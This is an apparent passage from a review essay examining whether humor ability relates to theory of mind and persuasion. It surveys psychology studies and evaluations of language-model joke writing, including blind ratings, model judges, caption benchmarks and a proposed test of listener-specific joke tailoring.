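In *A Theory of Mind investigation into the appreciation of visual jokes* (2005), Marjoram, Tansley and colleagues showed 63 uncaptioned cartoons to 20 people with schizophrenia, which often impairs theory of mind, and 20 healthy people of similar age and IQ. Thirty-two of the cartoons showed physical jokes, such as children on a row of swings knocking into each other like the balls of a Newton's cradle. In the other 31, a character was ignorant, mistaken or deceived, such as a man who thinks the guitar poking him in the back is a gun.

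The patients explained 73% of the physical cartoons correctly, compared with 88% for the control group. They explained 41% of the cartoons about minds correctly, compared with 73% for the control group. The gap between the groups was much larger when the joke depended on someone's beliefs, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for scores on the physical cartoons. But the control group also did worse on the cartoons about minds, and Marjoram and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have had trouble with harder cartoons in general.

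The patients rated the cartoons about as funny as the control group did, including the ones about minds, most of which they could not explain. The researchers had told everyone the cartoons were meant to be funny, which may have influenced the ratings. Still, a high rating is poor evidence that someone has understood a joke.

Aykan and Nalçacı (2018), in *Assessing Theory of Mind by Humor*, looked for a similar pattern in healthy students. Their test has 25 cartoons that require an understanding of people's thoughts, feelings or relationships and 10 that do not. For each cartoon, the student chooses the best of four statements of its meaning. Of 103 students, the 37 with the most autistic traits on a questionnaire had a median score of 17 on the 25 theory-of-mind cartoons, against 19 for the rest, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.034). The two groups did not differ significantly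 on the other 10 cartoons. Aykan and Nalçacı conclude that autistic traits are associated with poorer comprehension only when a joke requires theory of mind.

The averages do not support that conclusion well. The group with more autistic traits scored 1.11 points lower out of 25 (4.4 percentage points) on the cartoons about people and 0.45 points lower out of 10 (4.5 percentage points) on the others. The gap was practically the same, and it may have reached significance only for the cartoons about people partly because there were more of them. Across all the students, autistic traits correlated only weakly with scores on those cartoons (−0.14), and the correlation was not significant.

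Brain imaging gives more specific evidence that some jokes engage different processes from others. In *Temporo-parietal and fronto-parietal lobe contributions to theory of mind and executive control*, Chan and Lavallee (2015) scanned 27 adults while they read three kinds of jokes in Chinese and versions of them with unfunny endings.

- **Inference jokes** leave something for the reader to work out. A hopeless golfer keeps missing his ball and killing ants, until one ant shouts to the others to climb onto the ball.
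- **Exaggeration jokes** stretch a fact. A dentist seems to repeat a remark about a patient's deep cavities, but it is an echo.
- **Ambiguity jokes** rely on two meanings. A teacher explains that eggs come from hens and asks the children how they came to be here, and they answer that they took the school bus.

The temporoparietal junction, a region near the back of the brain that earlier studies had linked to reasoning about beliefs, responded more strongly to the inference jokes than to the other two kinds. This fits the ant joke, where the reader has to see that the ant expects the golfer to miss again. However, the researchers chose these jokes because they left a gap for the reader to fill, and filling it need not involve anyone's beliefs, so the region's activity might partly reflect inference in general. The results suggest that people understand puns without relying much on this region,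 so success with puns would be weak evidence of theory of mind even in a person.

People may find humor funnier when understanding it requires theory of mind. In *A Complexity Science Account of Humor*, Tschacher and Haken (2023) had 56 adults rate up to 50 humorous pictures, and the pictures that required theory of mind received higher ratings. The participants also watched a film and answered questions about what the characters were thinking. Their scores on these questions did not predict their ratings overall, but people with higher scores gave lower ratings to pictures that required no theory of mind.

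Some of the difference between the kinds of pictures may come from the choice of material. Sixteen of the 50 were images with two competing interpretations, including impossible figures in the style of M. C. Escher. These averaged 2.37 on a six-point scale, and the other 34 averaged 3.57. Most of the sixteen presumably required no theory of mind, and few people would expect an optical illusion to be as funny as a cartoon. If the difference is real, a joke-writer could use it by following a simple rule, such as writing about people who misunderstand each other, without modeling any particular reader.

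### Whether the tests are fair to autistic people

Many tests of theory of mind reward the answer that most people would give. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* describes a debate over whether autistic adults have impaired theory of mind. Some researchers urge caution because many tests rely on non-autistic ideas of normal social behavior and may unfairly disadvantage autistic people.

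To write the answer choices for their cartoon test, Aykan and Nalçacı collected interpretations from a pilot group and chose one as the "main meaning". Two of the other choices were "secondary meanings", which earned no credit. A lower score could therefore mean that a student missed the point, or that the student noticed something in the cartoon that most people consider less important.

Scoring answers as right or wrong can also hide the kind of mistake a person makes. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions*, a review of tests that use pictures, points out that such tests do not distinguish people who attribute too few thoughts to others from people who attribute too many. In Marjoram and colleagues' guitar cartoon, one unacceptable answer was that the couple were trying to push the man over to get on the bus first. Someone who gave that answer attributed the wrong motive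 to the couple, but would score the same as someone who noticed no motives at all.

Researchers can also study how people understand other minds by watching them talk. *Theory of mind in naturalistic conversations between autistic and typically developing children* used a scale to rate how children aged 8 to 16 took each other's minds into account during five minutes of unstructured conversation. Deaf people who learned language late tend to do poorly on false-belief tasks, and in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, Begby asks how much weight to give those results when the same people have been observed managing complex everyday activities.

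This affects the argument about humor because researchers often treat autistic people as a natural test case. An autistic person's joke might fall flat because the listeners have different tastes or expectations, and the same mismatch might lower the person's score on a theory-of-mind test. Low scores and fewer jokes that others enjoy would then occur together without showing that joke-making requires theory of mind, even though this pattern would seem to support steps 2 and 3.

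### Adults who write jokes

There is little direct evidence on whether adults who write better jokes are also better at understanding other minds. Research on adults' humor ability has focused on intelligence, creativity and personality. In the usual test, people write cartoon captions and judges rate how funny the captions are, which at least measures the quality of the humor and not just the amount.

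De Gruyter's *Clever Children Tell Better Jokes* (2021), a press release about a study of Turkish schoolchildren, reports that humor and intelligence are much more strongly linked in children than in adults. More than 200 children wrote captions for 10 cartoons, and seven experts rated the captions. According to Neuroscience News, which published the release under the same title, intelligence explained 68% of the differences in humor ability. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.82, which is extremely high for two psychological tests, so the result would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

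The figures for adults are much lower. In *Broadening Humor*, people who described themselves as witty scored slightly higher on a test of verbal intelligence (a correlation of 0.19). Their self-described wit correlated much more strongly (0.48) with their own ratings of their verbal intelligence, which suggests that people who think well of their wit also think well of their verbal ability. *Motivational Factors in the Typical Display of Humor and Creative Potential* found that people who said they often made witty remarks also came up with more ideas on a verbal creativity test. Both studies relied on people's descriptions of their own wit, and nobody rated their jokes.

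Humor and theory of mind could be correlated because of intelligence, even if neither ability depended on the other. A child with good verbal reasoning might write a better caption and also follow a complicated story about Nick and his teddy. A study comparing joke-writing with theory of mind would therefore have to control for intelligence. If the figure of 68% is anywhere near right, that would leave little for theory of mind to explain.

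Caption tests may also miss the kind of humor most relevant here. *Heritability of Humor Production Ability* (Greengross, Segal and colleagues, 2025) used one to study whether twins resemble each other in how funny they are. PsyPost's *Is humor inherited* notes that everyday humor is often spontaneous and arises from conversation, while writing a caption alone is somewhat artificial. Most of the twins were over 60 and the judges were younger, so their tastes may have differed, and the twins had no way of learning what the judges liked. At best, a caption test measures how well someone can model a generic audience. A funny caption doesn't show that its writer could have made "What's due this time?" work on the right person.

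### Persuasion and theory of mind in children

The evidence on persuasion is somewhat more direct, because psychologists have tested children's persuasion and theory of mind together several times. *Nimble negotiators* (Peterson, Slaughter and Wellman, 2018) gave theory-of-mind tests to 167 children aged 3 to 12, some of them deaf or autistic, and had them try to persuade someone in unscripted conversations. In all groups, older children used more sophisticated and informative arguments. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) found that children who understood that people can hide their emotions tended to produce a wider variety of arguments.

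Barajas and colleagues ran their own study with 143 children. Each child imagined having already eaten one slice of cake at a friend's party and had to persuade the friend's mother to hand over the last one. The experimenter played the mother and, whatever the child said, asked for another argument, up to three in all. "You have made the richest cake I have ever tasted", which is about the mother, scored higher than "I am very hungry", which is about the child's own needs.

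Barajas and colleagues separated understanding beliefs from understanding emotions. Scores for emotions correlated with persuasion at 0.32, and scores for beliefs at only 0.08, which was not significant. They suggest that most children in this age range already understand beliefs well enough to persuade, so the remaining differences in persuasion depend on understanding emotions. Earlier studies, some with younger children, did find a link between persuasion and understanding beliefs.

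These results support the idea behind step 4, that knowing what someone thinks or feels helps in persuading them. But the link is partly a result of the scoring. Children earned more points for arguments about the mother's interests or feelings, and a child who is good at thinking about other people's feelings will produce more of those. Nobody measured whether the arguments would have persuaded a mother to give the child the cake, and a simple "please" might well have worked.

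None of these studies measured joking and persuasion in the same children, so the connection between the two has to come through theory of mind, and that connection can be very weak. Suppose humor correlates with theory of mind at 0.20, as in the classmate study, and persuasion correlates with it at 0.32. If theory of mind were the only thing linking humor and persuasion, their correlation would be

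0.20 × 0.32 = 0.064,

so humor would account for less than half of 1% of the variation in persuasion. Other influences could make the true figure much higher or lower. The two correlations are mathematically consistent with anything from −0.86 to 0.99. They come from different tests and different children, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how little the separate links establish about whether funny children are persuasive.

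### Why language models may differ

Even a strong correlation in people might not hold for language models. Children learn to joke, persuade and understand others at about the same time and largely from the same conversations. A child who spends a lot of time with talkative relatives may improve at all three, which would make the abilities correlated even if none requires the others. A model learns from text and from people's ratings of its replies. Its developers could add thousands of jokes to its training data without improving its performance on false-belief tasks.

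People also have abilities that telling a joke does not require. Someone who has memorized 25 good jokes still understands friends and colleagues as an ordinary person does, so we can reasonably expect them to notice when a joke has hurt somebody. We cannot expect the same of a model just because it can repeat those 25 jokes.

The connection between language and theory of mind varies even in people. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites research in which theory of mind helped children understand metaphors at eight or nine but mattered less as they grew older. Irony seems to depend on theory of mind more than most uses of language do, yet *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models* argues that reasoning about minds is not always central to how listeners understand it, particularly when shallower processing is enough. If people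 can take such shortcuts, a model trained on vast amounts of ironic text probably can too. Persuasion may also be possible without theory of mind, since Moore and colleagues found that a model could persuade people without planning theory of mind.

Researchers could look for the correlation in language models by testing many of them on humor, theory of mind and persuasion. They would have to control for general ability, as Paine and colleagues controlled for age and vocabulary, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. Without that adjustment, humor and theory of mind could correlate simply because both improve with general ability, just as taller children do better on false-belief tasks because they are older.

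## Blind comparisons of jokes written by models and by people

Step 2 of the argument is about speakers who are reliably funny, so it applies to language models only if people find their jokes funny. Researchers usually test this with blind comparisons, in which raters judge jokes without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, so that their opinions of AI don't affect their ratings.

In Jentzsch and Kersting's 2023 study, ChatGPT mostly repeated the same 25 jokes, but a year later models compared well with ordinary people. Kim and Chilton cite a 2024 study by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz in which crowdworkers rated ChatGPT's jokes funnier than those of other crowdworkers. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes a blind study from 2024 in which careful prompting, including a brainstorming step, produced jokes about as good as human ones. But *Humor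 in AI* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude still fell short of the best human contestants at captioning cartoons.

### Instagram captions and celebrity roasts

HumorSkills, Kim and Chilton's captioning system, follows some of the steps a comedy writer might take. It describes an image in detail, lists what might be funny about it and looks for everyday conflicts that resemble the scene. For example, it captioned a photo of someone hosing down a demolition site "Me mopping up my last relationship".

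For *AI Humor Generation*, Kim and Chilton (2025) recruited 32 raters through university clubs and classes. They advertised for members of Gen Z (roughly, people born between the late 1990s and the early 2010s) who liked Instagram captions, without mentioning AI. For each image, the raters saw 15 captions in random order and scored them from 1 ("not funny") to 5 ("very funny").

| Source of captions | Selection | Average rating |
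|---|---|---|
| Instagram users | The five comments with the most upvotes | 2.35 |
| HumorSkills | Five that a ranking model chose from 30 | 2.27 |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | Five captions, with no ranking step | 2.06 |

The Instagram users' captions were probably a little funnier than those from HumorSkills. The difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), and the 95% confidence interval for the human lead runs from −0.001 to 0.157. Even the top of that range is a small difference on a five-point scale. Kim and Chilton's conclusion that HumorSkills was as funny as the top human captions is therefore slightly too strong. More importantly, all three averages were below 3, the rating for "somewhat funny".

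The highest-rated caption in the study, with a score of 3.62, was HumorSkills' "minecraft character looking ahh", written for a picture of a man whose head looked square. GPT-4o's best caption for the same picture was about cropping a photo and scored 2.79. The Minecraft caption uses slang and a video game that many of the raters grew up with, so it seems to draw on a model of that group. However, Kim and Chilton supplied much of that model. They chose the Instagram accounts that provided the training examples and put a list of typical Gen Z experiences into the prompt. They also did not show the captions to older people, so it is unclear whether the captions suited Gen Z in particular or were funnier than GPT-4o's in general.

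The 2026 version of the paper reports the same ratings from the same 32 raters, so it is not a replication. Both versions include two smaller tests on images unlike those HumorSkills was built for. HumorSkills scored 2.19 to GPT-4o's 1.90 on everyday photos and 2.18 to 2.00 on museum art, but neither test included human captions.

*The Roast of GPT4o* (Jens Lemmens and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*) compared GPT-4o with professional comedians. Participants rated snippets from Comedy Central's celebrity roasts alongside roasts by GPT-4o, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Participants also had trouble telling which were which. The comedians may have been at a disadvantage, because a joke written for the stage is probably less funny as a snippet in a survey. Roasting a celebrity requires knowing what the public knows about that person,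 which calls for a model of a generic audience.

Both studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so newer models may be funnier than these results suggest.

### Contests between models

In 2025, SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, announced its first humor-writing contest, MWAHAHA ("Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate"). According to SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), each joke had to include two words that rarely occur together or relate to a given news headline, which makes it hard to reuse a joke from the web. In another part, the entries were captions for animated images. Voters saw two entries for the same prompt and chose the funnier one. According to the MWAHAHA results page, the voters included members of the public and paid annotators.

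*SemEval-2026 Task 1: MWAHAHA* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 teams submitted systems. Many were elaborate. For example, the system described in *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell, 2026) prompted a model with jokes in the styles of different comedians and used a smaller model to assess the results. Yet the organizers' baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the contest.

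Tikhonov and Ivanov built one of the systems that it tied with. Their system generated 50 jokes per prompt, using two Claude models and GPT-5, and chose among them with a preference model trained on people's votes. It ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. In English its rating was 1041, with a 95% confidence interval from 1009 to 1064. On the usual scale for such ratings, which comes from chess, a system rated *d* points above another should win a fraction

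P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their contests. The interval is 55 points wide, and a system rated 55 points higher would win only about 58% of the time. Differences between the leading systems were therefore probably small.

MWAHAHA cannot show whether models are as funny as people, because it included no human-written jokes. The systems also had no information about individual voters, so at best they could have modeled a generic audience. The baseline's success suggests that, with little help, a good general-purpose model can do this as well as the more elaborate systems.

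In *Multi-Agent Comedy Club*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether audience reactions improve a model's comedy. They simulated a club in which five performers wrote stand-up monologues on 50 topics. In one version, three critics and 26 audience members discussed each round, and the program stored their most useful comments and gave them to the performers in later rounds. In the other version, nobody commented. GPT-4o-mini played every part in both versions.

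Five human raters then compared 250 pairs of monologues without knowing which version each came from. In 189 pairs (75.6%), most of the raters preferred the monologue from the club with discussion. They also gave that club's monologues higher average ratings for amusement (2.85 versus 2.33 on a five-point scale) and aggressive humor (2.69 versus 2.26).

The discussion improved the monologues, but it may not have done so by teaching the performers about an audience. The stored comments included writing advice, and the later monologues committed to a premise earlier and ended more decisively, which would improve a routine for almost anyone. The performers in the other version received no extra text, so the comparison can't show whether the audience's reactions added anything beyond what general advice on comedy writing would have. The five people who rated the monologues were also a different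 audience from the simulated one.

### Models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers have language models judge the jokes instead. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) ran a tournament between nine models, with no human jokes included. Each model wrote jokes for 300 prompts from MWAHAHA and 400 others, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B chose the funnier joke in every pairing, 25,200 in all. GPT-5 came first on both sets of prompts, winning 84% of its comparisons, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second.

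A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, ranked the models almost identically. On each set of prompts, it disagreed with the first judge about the order of only two of the 36 pairs of models. But step 2 is about amusing people, and the two judges could share biases that people do not have.

Ajayi and Mitra therefore had three people judge 90 of the pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.416 among the three people and 0.432 with Llama included, so Llama's judgments matched the people's about as well as the people's matched each other's. This supports using Llama as a judge, although the sample is small.

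Model judges did worse in other studies. In the same proceedings as the roast study, Jatin Agrawal and Radhika Mamidi report on jokes from five sizes of the Qwen3 model. A model judge ranked the versions exactly by size, while human annotators found no significant overall difference. The annotators did prefer the largest version on themes where they agreed with each other (*p* = 0.039), so the judge may have exaggerated a real effect. The jokes' length and order also influenced the judge much more than they influenced people. When Tikhonov and Ivanov simply asked a language model which of two jokes was better, it matched people's choices only 32% to 41% of the time across three collections of jokes, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

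A judge's preferences affect the results more when the judge also helped select the training data. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) trained a small model on jokes by two larger ones, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B. The larger models wrote 24 jokes for each prompt in the voices of six characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist, and Llama 3.3 70B picked the best ten. Llama then judged the trained model's own jokes and placed it third out of 15 models, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This ranking is not surprising, because the small model had learned from jokes Llama picked. Qwen 2.5 72B also rated the small model highly, but that judge belongs to the same family as Qwen 2.5 32B, which wrote some of the training jokes.

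In a human check on 60 pairs, Llama matched the consensus on 35 (58.3%). Ajayi and Mitra describe this as well above chance, but if ties are ignored, random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight.

After further training on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, the small model's rating fell from 1,084 to 653. The paper's explanation is that stand-up relies on live delivery and works less well in writing. The judge may also prefer jokes that sound like a language model's, which would make a contest between human and model jokes unfair.

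### Disagreement between people

People often disagree about which joke is funnier. In the comedy club study, all five raters made the same choice for only 73 of the 250 pairs. The vote counts imply that two raters picked at random would agree on about 62% of pairs, when chance alone would produce about 50%. A common measure of agreement, kappa, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

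κ = (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.24.

Hong and colleagues report agreement of 0.237 among their raters, which they describe as fair. The raters agreed more closely on how much particular qualities of the writing had improved.

In Kim and Chilton's test with everyday photos, some raters gave higher scores than others regardless of the caption. These differences between raters accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores that remained after accounting for which system wrote the captions.

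With this much variation, a small study can easily miss a real difference. The roast study found no significant difference, but that is weak evidence that GPT-4o was as funny as the comedians. A larger study, or one in which the same people rated many more jokes, might have found a difference.

Average ratings also don't show who liked which jokes. A joke that half the raters love and half dislike can get the same average as one that everybody finds mildly amusing. J. A. Meaney, who later co-organized MWAHAHA, criticized such averaging in *Crossing the Line* (2020) and proposed recording raters' demographic details so that researchers could group their ratings more sensibly. Grouped ratings would still show only whether a joke appealed to a group, and its members can have very different tastes.

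### Choosing the best jokes

Comparisons with people are often unfair to the model. Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that the human jokes have usually been selected by comedians or online voters, while the model's jokes are mostly unfiltered. For example, users had already voted for the best Instagram captions. Comparing a model with crowdworkers avoids this problem, but beating people who are not comedy writers is a lower standard.

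Selection can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose that one in ten of a model's jokes is funny, and that it writes 50. The probability that at least one is funny is

1 − 0.9^50 = 0.995.

Someone who could always recognize a funny joke would find one almost every time, while someone choosing at random would succeed only 10% of the time. The difference comes entirely from knowing what the audience will like. Real selectors are far from perfect, since Tikhonov and Ivanov's system chose from 50 jokes and still only tied with the MWAHAHA baseline in English.

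Some of HumorSkills' lead over GPT-4o may come from its ranking step, which GPT-4o didn't have, rather than from better writing. Kim and Chilton could have tested this by having GPT-4o also write 30 captions and ranking them with the same model.

Kim and Chilton report that audiences only slightly preferred human jokes to GPT-4's in a live comedy study where comedians chose which of GPT-4's jokes to perform. In a direct conversation with GPT-4, nobody would remove the bad jokes before the user saw them.

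### Originality and the intended listener

A model could get high ratings with memorized jokes, so a comparison also needs to check that the jokes are new. MWAHAHA's unusual prompts make copying harder, but a model could still adapt an old joke to a new headline. Kim and Chilton acknowledge that they did not measure originality. They argue that captions tied to details of a particular image are more likely to be original, which is plausible but needs checking.

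In another paper from the 2026 workshop, Ori Amir and colleagues tried to automate the check for originality. They took 400 jokes by GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 and 80 from a benchmark built with a joke-writing program, and compared them to a million jokes from Reddit. Three professional comedians rated the 480 jokes for originality. The best combination of automatic measures correlated with the comedians' ratings at 0.40. The researchers calculate that this is most of the correlation any measure could achieve, given how much the comedians disagreed. Such a program could help researchers find jokes that may be unoriginal, but it could not establish that a particular joke is original.

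If a model's jokes are new and people like them, the model is probably not just repeating what it has memorized. It could still be imitating a comic style or relying on a generic picture of its audience. Blind ratings cannot rule out either possibility, because the model usually has no information about the raters.

Blind ratings by strangers are badly suited to situational humor. Most strangers would give "What's due this time?" a low score, so a system that is excellent at joking with people it knows could score lower than one with a good supply of stock jokes. Kim and Chilton note that most everyday humor happens among friends and draws on inside knowledge, and they suggest tailoring jokes to a group as future work.

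Researchers could test whether a system models individual listeners by letting it talk with each rater before it writes any jokes. Each rater would then score some jokes written for her and some written for another rater, without knowing which were which. If the raters consistently preferred the jokes written for them, the system must have used something it learned about them.

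## Tests of whether models can predict what a given audience finds funny

Comparing people's ratings of jokes written for them with their ratings of jokes written for someone else gives a simple measure of listener-specific modeling. In the smallest version of this swap test, a model chats with two people, A and B, and writes a joke for each, and both people rate both jokes blind, from 1 to 10. If f(A's joke, B) stands for B's rating of the joke written for A, then

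D = [f(A's joke, A) + f(B's joke, B) − f(A's joke, B) − f(B's joke, A)] / 2.

D is the average number of points a joke gains when the person it was written for rates it. The ratings in this table are invented.

| | A's joke, A | B's joke, B | A's joke, B | B's joke, A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Second model | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The second model would win an ordinary blind comparison because its jokes average 6.5, compared with 5.5 for the first model's. But A and B rated each of its jokes identically, so there is no evidence that it models individual listeners.

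The formula works because it cancels everything except the match between joke and listener. Treat each rating as the sum of the joke's quality *q*, the rater's generosity *g* and a bonus *m* if the joke was written for that rater. Then

D = [(q_A + g_A + m) + (q_B + g_B + m) − (q_A + g_B) − (q_B + g_A)] / 2 = m.

A system could get a high D without knowing anything about the user's taste, by working some detail from the conversation into every joke. The user with the spice rack would rate "What's due this time?" far higher than a stranger would, only because the stranger wouldn't understand it. Telling both raters the background would solve this. If A is a nurse and B drives a truck, a system could also get a high D by knowing only what each group tends to find funny, so it would be better to pair nurses with nurses.

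The test would need many pairs of listeners. If each rating has a random error of about one point, D for a single pair will have a similar error. Averaging over 100 pairs would reduce the error to about 0.1, which is barely small enough to detect a true D of 0.2.

No published study appears to have run this test on a model's jokes with human listeners, but some of the necessary data exist. Jester, a joke-recommendation website from the University of California, Berkeley, has collected individual users' ratings of existing jokes. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behavior, includes 136 questions from Jester with an average of 779 responses each. It does not divide these users into groups, so a model needs only a generic audience model to do well. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) builds a profile of each Jester user, including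 the user's average rating, up to 15 favorite jokes and up to 10 least favorite ones. These profiles are listener-specific, but a model could use the average alone to predict that a generous user will give high ratings, an effect that D would cancel out.

### Learning what a crowd likes

Tikhonov and Ivanov built their entry for the MWAHAHA joke-writing contest around predicting which jokes people would choose. They argue that current models can easily write plausible jokes, and that the hard part is picking the one an audience will like best.

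1. Language models brainstorm associations with the prompt and combine them into 50 candidate jokes. The program discards near-duplicates and jokes that break the contest's rules.
2. A language model reads pairs of jokes that people have already compared and lists 7 to 10 differences between the jokes in each pair. The program groups thousands of these descriptions into 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration, dark humor and a clear punchline.
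3. For any two candidates, a language model estimates which one fits each feature better, giving 17 numbers between 0 and 1.
4. A regression fitted to people's past choices weights these numbers and predicts which joke people would prefer.
5. The program combines many such predictions into a ranking, much as a chess league ranks players from individual games.

One pair of jokes in the paper is about a person who knows every digit of pi but forgets the order, and a friend whose fear of pi is "irrational". The model rated the first joke higher for natural dialogue and the second higher for wordplay. Which joke people will prefer depends on how much they care about each feature, which the regression estimates from their past choices.

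Tikhonov and Ivanov trained and tested this method on three sets of choices: votes on Reddit, comparisons by crowdworkers, and comparisons by visitors to Humor Arena, a website where people judge one-liners written by language models. The table shows how often the predictions were right. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on crowdworkers | Tested on Humor Arena |
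|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Crowdworkers | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

On average, the method was right 75% of the time about the audience it had learned from and 60.5% of the time about a different one, so it kept about two-fifths of its advantage over chance when the audience changed. Some features, including a clear punchline, helped with every audience, while others helped only with some. This fits the idea that a predictor can learn both what people in general enjoy and what a particular audience does.

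However, the jokes changed along with the audience. Reddit users had voted on jokes that other users posted, while visitors to Humor Arena compared jokes written by models. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar jokes rather than the audience's different taste. Having both groups judge the same jokes would separate the two explanations.

The researchers had planned to use votes from a trial phase to tune their system to the contest's voters, but the organizers' procedure did not allow it. They used the Humor Arena choices instead, so the system entered the contest tuned to a different audience.

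### A judge that did worse than guessing

When Tikhonov and Ivanov asked a language model for the better of two jokes, without the 17 features, it did worse than chance with all three audiences. It was right 41% of the time on Reddit, 37% on Humor Arena and 32% with the crowdworkers. If the model chose a joke every time, the audiences preferred the other joke 59% to 68% of the time.

Tikhonov and Ivanov do not explain these scores. The model may tend to prefer jokes that people dislike. A preference for jokes by language models could also produce that pattern in a mix of human and machine jokes, but it could not explain the Reddit result, because people posted all of those jokes.

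The scores could also be an artifact of how the researchers counted ties. If the model called 30% of the pairs ties and the researchers counted those as errors, it would score 35% by guessing on the rest. Ties may also explain why a version of their method that rated each joke separately, and so could give two jokes the same score, got only 45% on the Humor Arena choices even though it had trained on choices from that site. Model judges in other studies of humor usually score at or above chance, so a counting problem is at least as likely as a real preference for unfunny jokes.

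### New Yorker captions

*The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption every week, and readers submit thousands of captions and rate them. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned this weekly contest into a benchmark in which models match captions to cartoons, choose the better of two captions and explain the jokes. It became the standard test of whether models understand humor. At first, models did much worse than people.

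Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, tried to close the gap in the ranking task. They gave models pairs of captions, one from a contest's ten most popular and one ranked about 1,000th. They also made harder pairs, with one caption ranked in the 30s and the other just above 300. The models worked from descriptions of the cartoons written by GPT-4o, and the researchers corrected the 23.5% that contained errors. They also had o1-preview explain each caption.

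They then tried two ways of conveying the audience's taste. The first was to give a model a persona, such as a literature student, a lawyer or Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor. On a sample of 200 pairs, the best of nine personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%, a gain of six pairs. The Mankoff persona made no difference, and every persona lowered o3-mini's accuracy.

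The second way, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions labeled with the crowd's preferences, worked much better. The experts in the table judged fewer pairs and saw the actual cartoons, so the comparison with them is approximate.

| | Top ten vs. about 1,000th | 30s vs. 300s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the best prompt | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five experts | 78.0% | 61.6% |
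| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The real Mankoff did best among the experts. A description of *New Yorker* readers, whom GPT-4o had presumably already read about, did little to help it predict their votes. Examples of what they had voted for helped more. The fine-tuned model still learned only the average taste of a large crowd, so it would be unable to tell a reader who loves puns from one who hates them.

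Mankoff also coauthored a later paper from Koç University in Istanbul, *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026). The team trained open models in three stages based on incongruity and resolution. They first trained the models on discussions by expert caption writers, then on worked examples that identify what is odd about a cartoon and how the caption makes sense of it. In one example, a passenger on a plane complains that a giant amoeba should have bought two seats, single-celled or not. Finally, the models practiced choosing captions and were rewarded for correct answers, for reasoning that mentioned the important parts of the picture, and for style.

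The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) reported that the best model predicted readers' preferences 76.1% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people without special expertise. The model's score comes from the standard benchmark, and it did much worse on Zhou and colleagues' two kinds of pairs.

| | Standard ranking | Top ten vs. about 1,000th | 30s vs. 300s |
|---|---|---|---|
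| Koç University's largest model | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Non-experts | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| One expert | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Vural and colleagues suggest that experts value originality and craft while the public prefers captions that are easier to get, which would explain why the expert was so much worse at predicting the crowd. The perfect score may also reflect memory, since the standard task uses captions from the contest's finalists, and someone who had followed the contest for years might remember which ones won. The results illustrate how someone can know a lot about humor and still misjudge an audience, but they are weak evidence because they come from one person, and Zhou and colleagues' five experts predicted the crowd better than chance.

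### What models choose when nobody describes the audience

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence on a black card with a phrase on a white card, and a judge picks the funniest result. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) took 4,947 rounds from an online version in which one person had chosen from ten white cards. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, chose from the same cards twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

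The models picked the same card as the person in 13% to 18% of rounds, against 10% expected by chance. Always picking the white card that had been most popular with other players would have matched the person's choice in 19.1% of rounds, without using the sentence on the black card. That method relied on data from 84,110 earlier rounds, none of which were given to the models.

Any two models agreed with each other 21% to 45% of the time, much more often than they agreed with people. Some of this agreement came from picking the same topics. Every model except GPT-5.2 chose bodily humor in 31% to 40% of its picks, compared with 21% for people. All five models chose cards about politics or identity less often than people did. Card order also affected the choices, with Grok 4 favoring the last card and DeepSeek-V3.2 the third. Fettach and colleagues could predict 36% of Grok's choices from the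 cards' topics and positions alone, without seeing the black card.

These results are limited evidence about audience modeling because the researchers asked the models for the funniest card, not the card that a particular player would choose. A model that understood its audience very well might still have given its own top choice. It is also unclear how well anyone could do at this task, because only one person judged each round and another person might often have chosen differently. The researchers found no clear differences in how well the models matched different demographic groups, but they had too few players to detect small ones.

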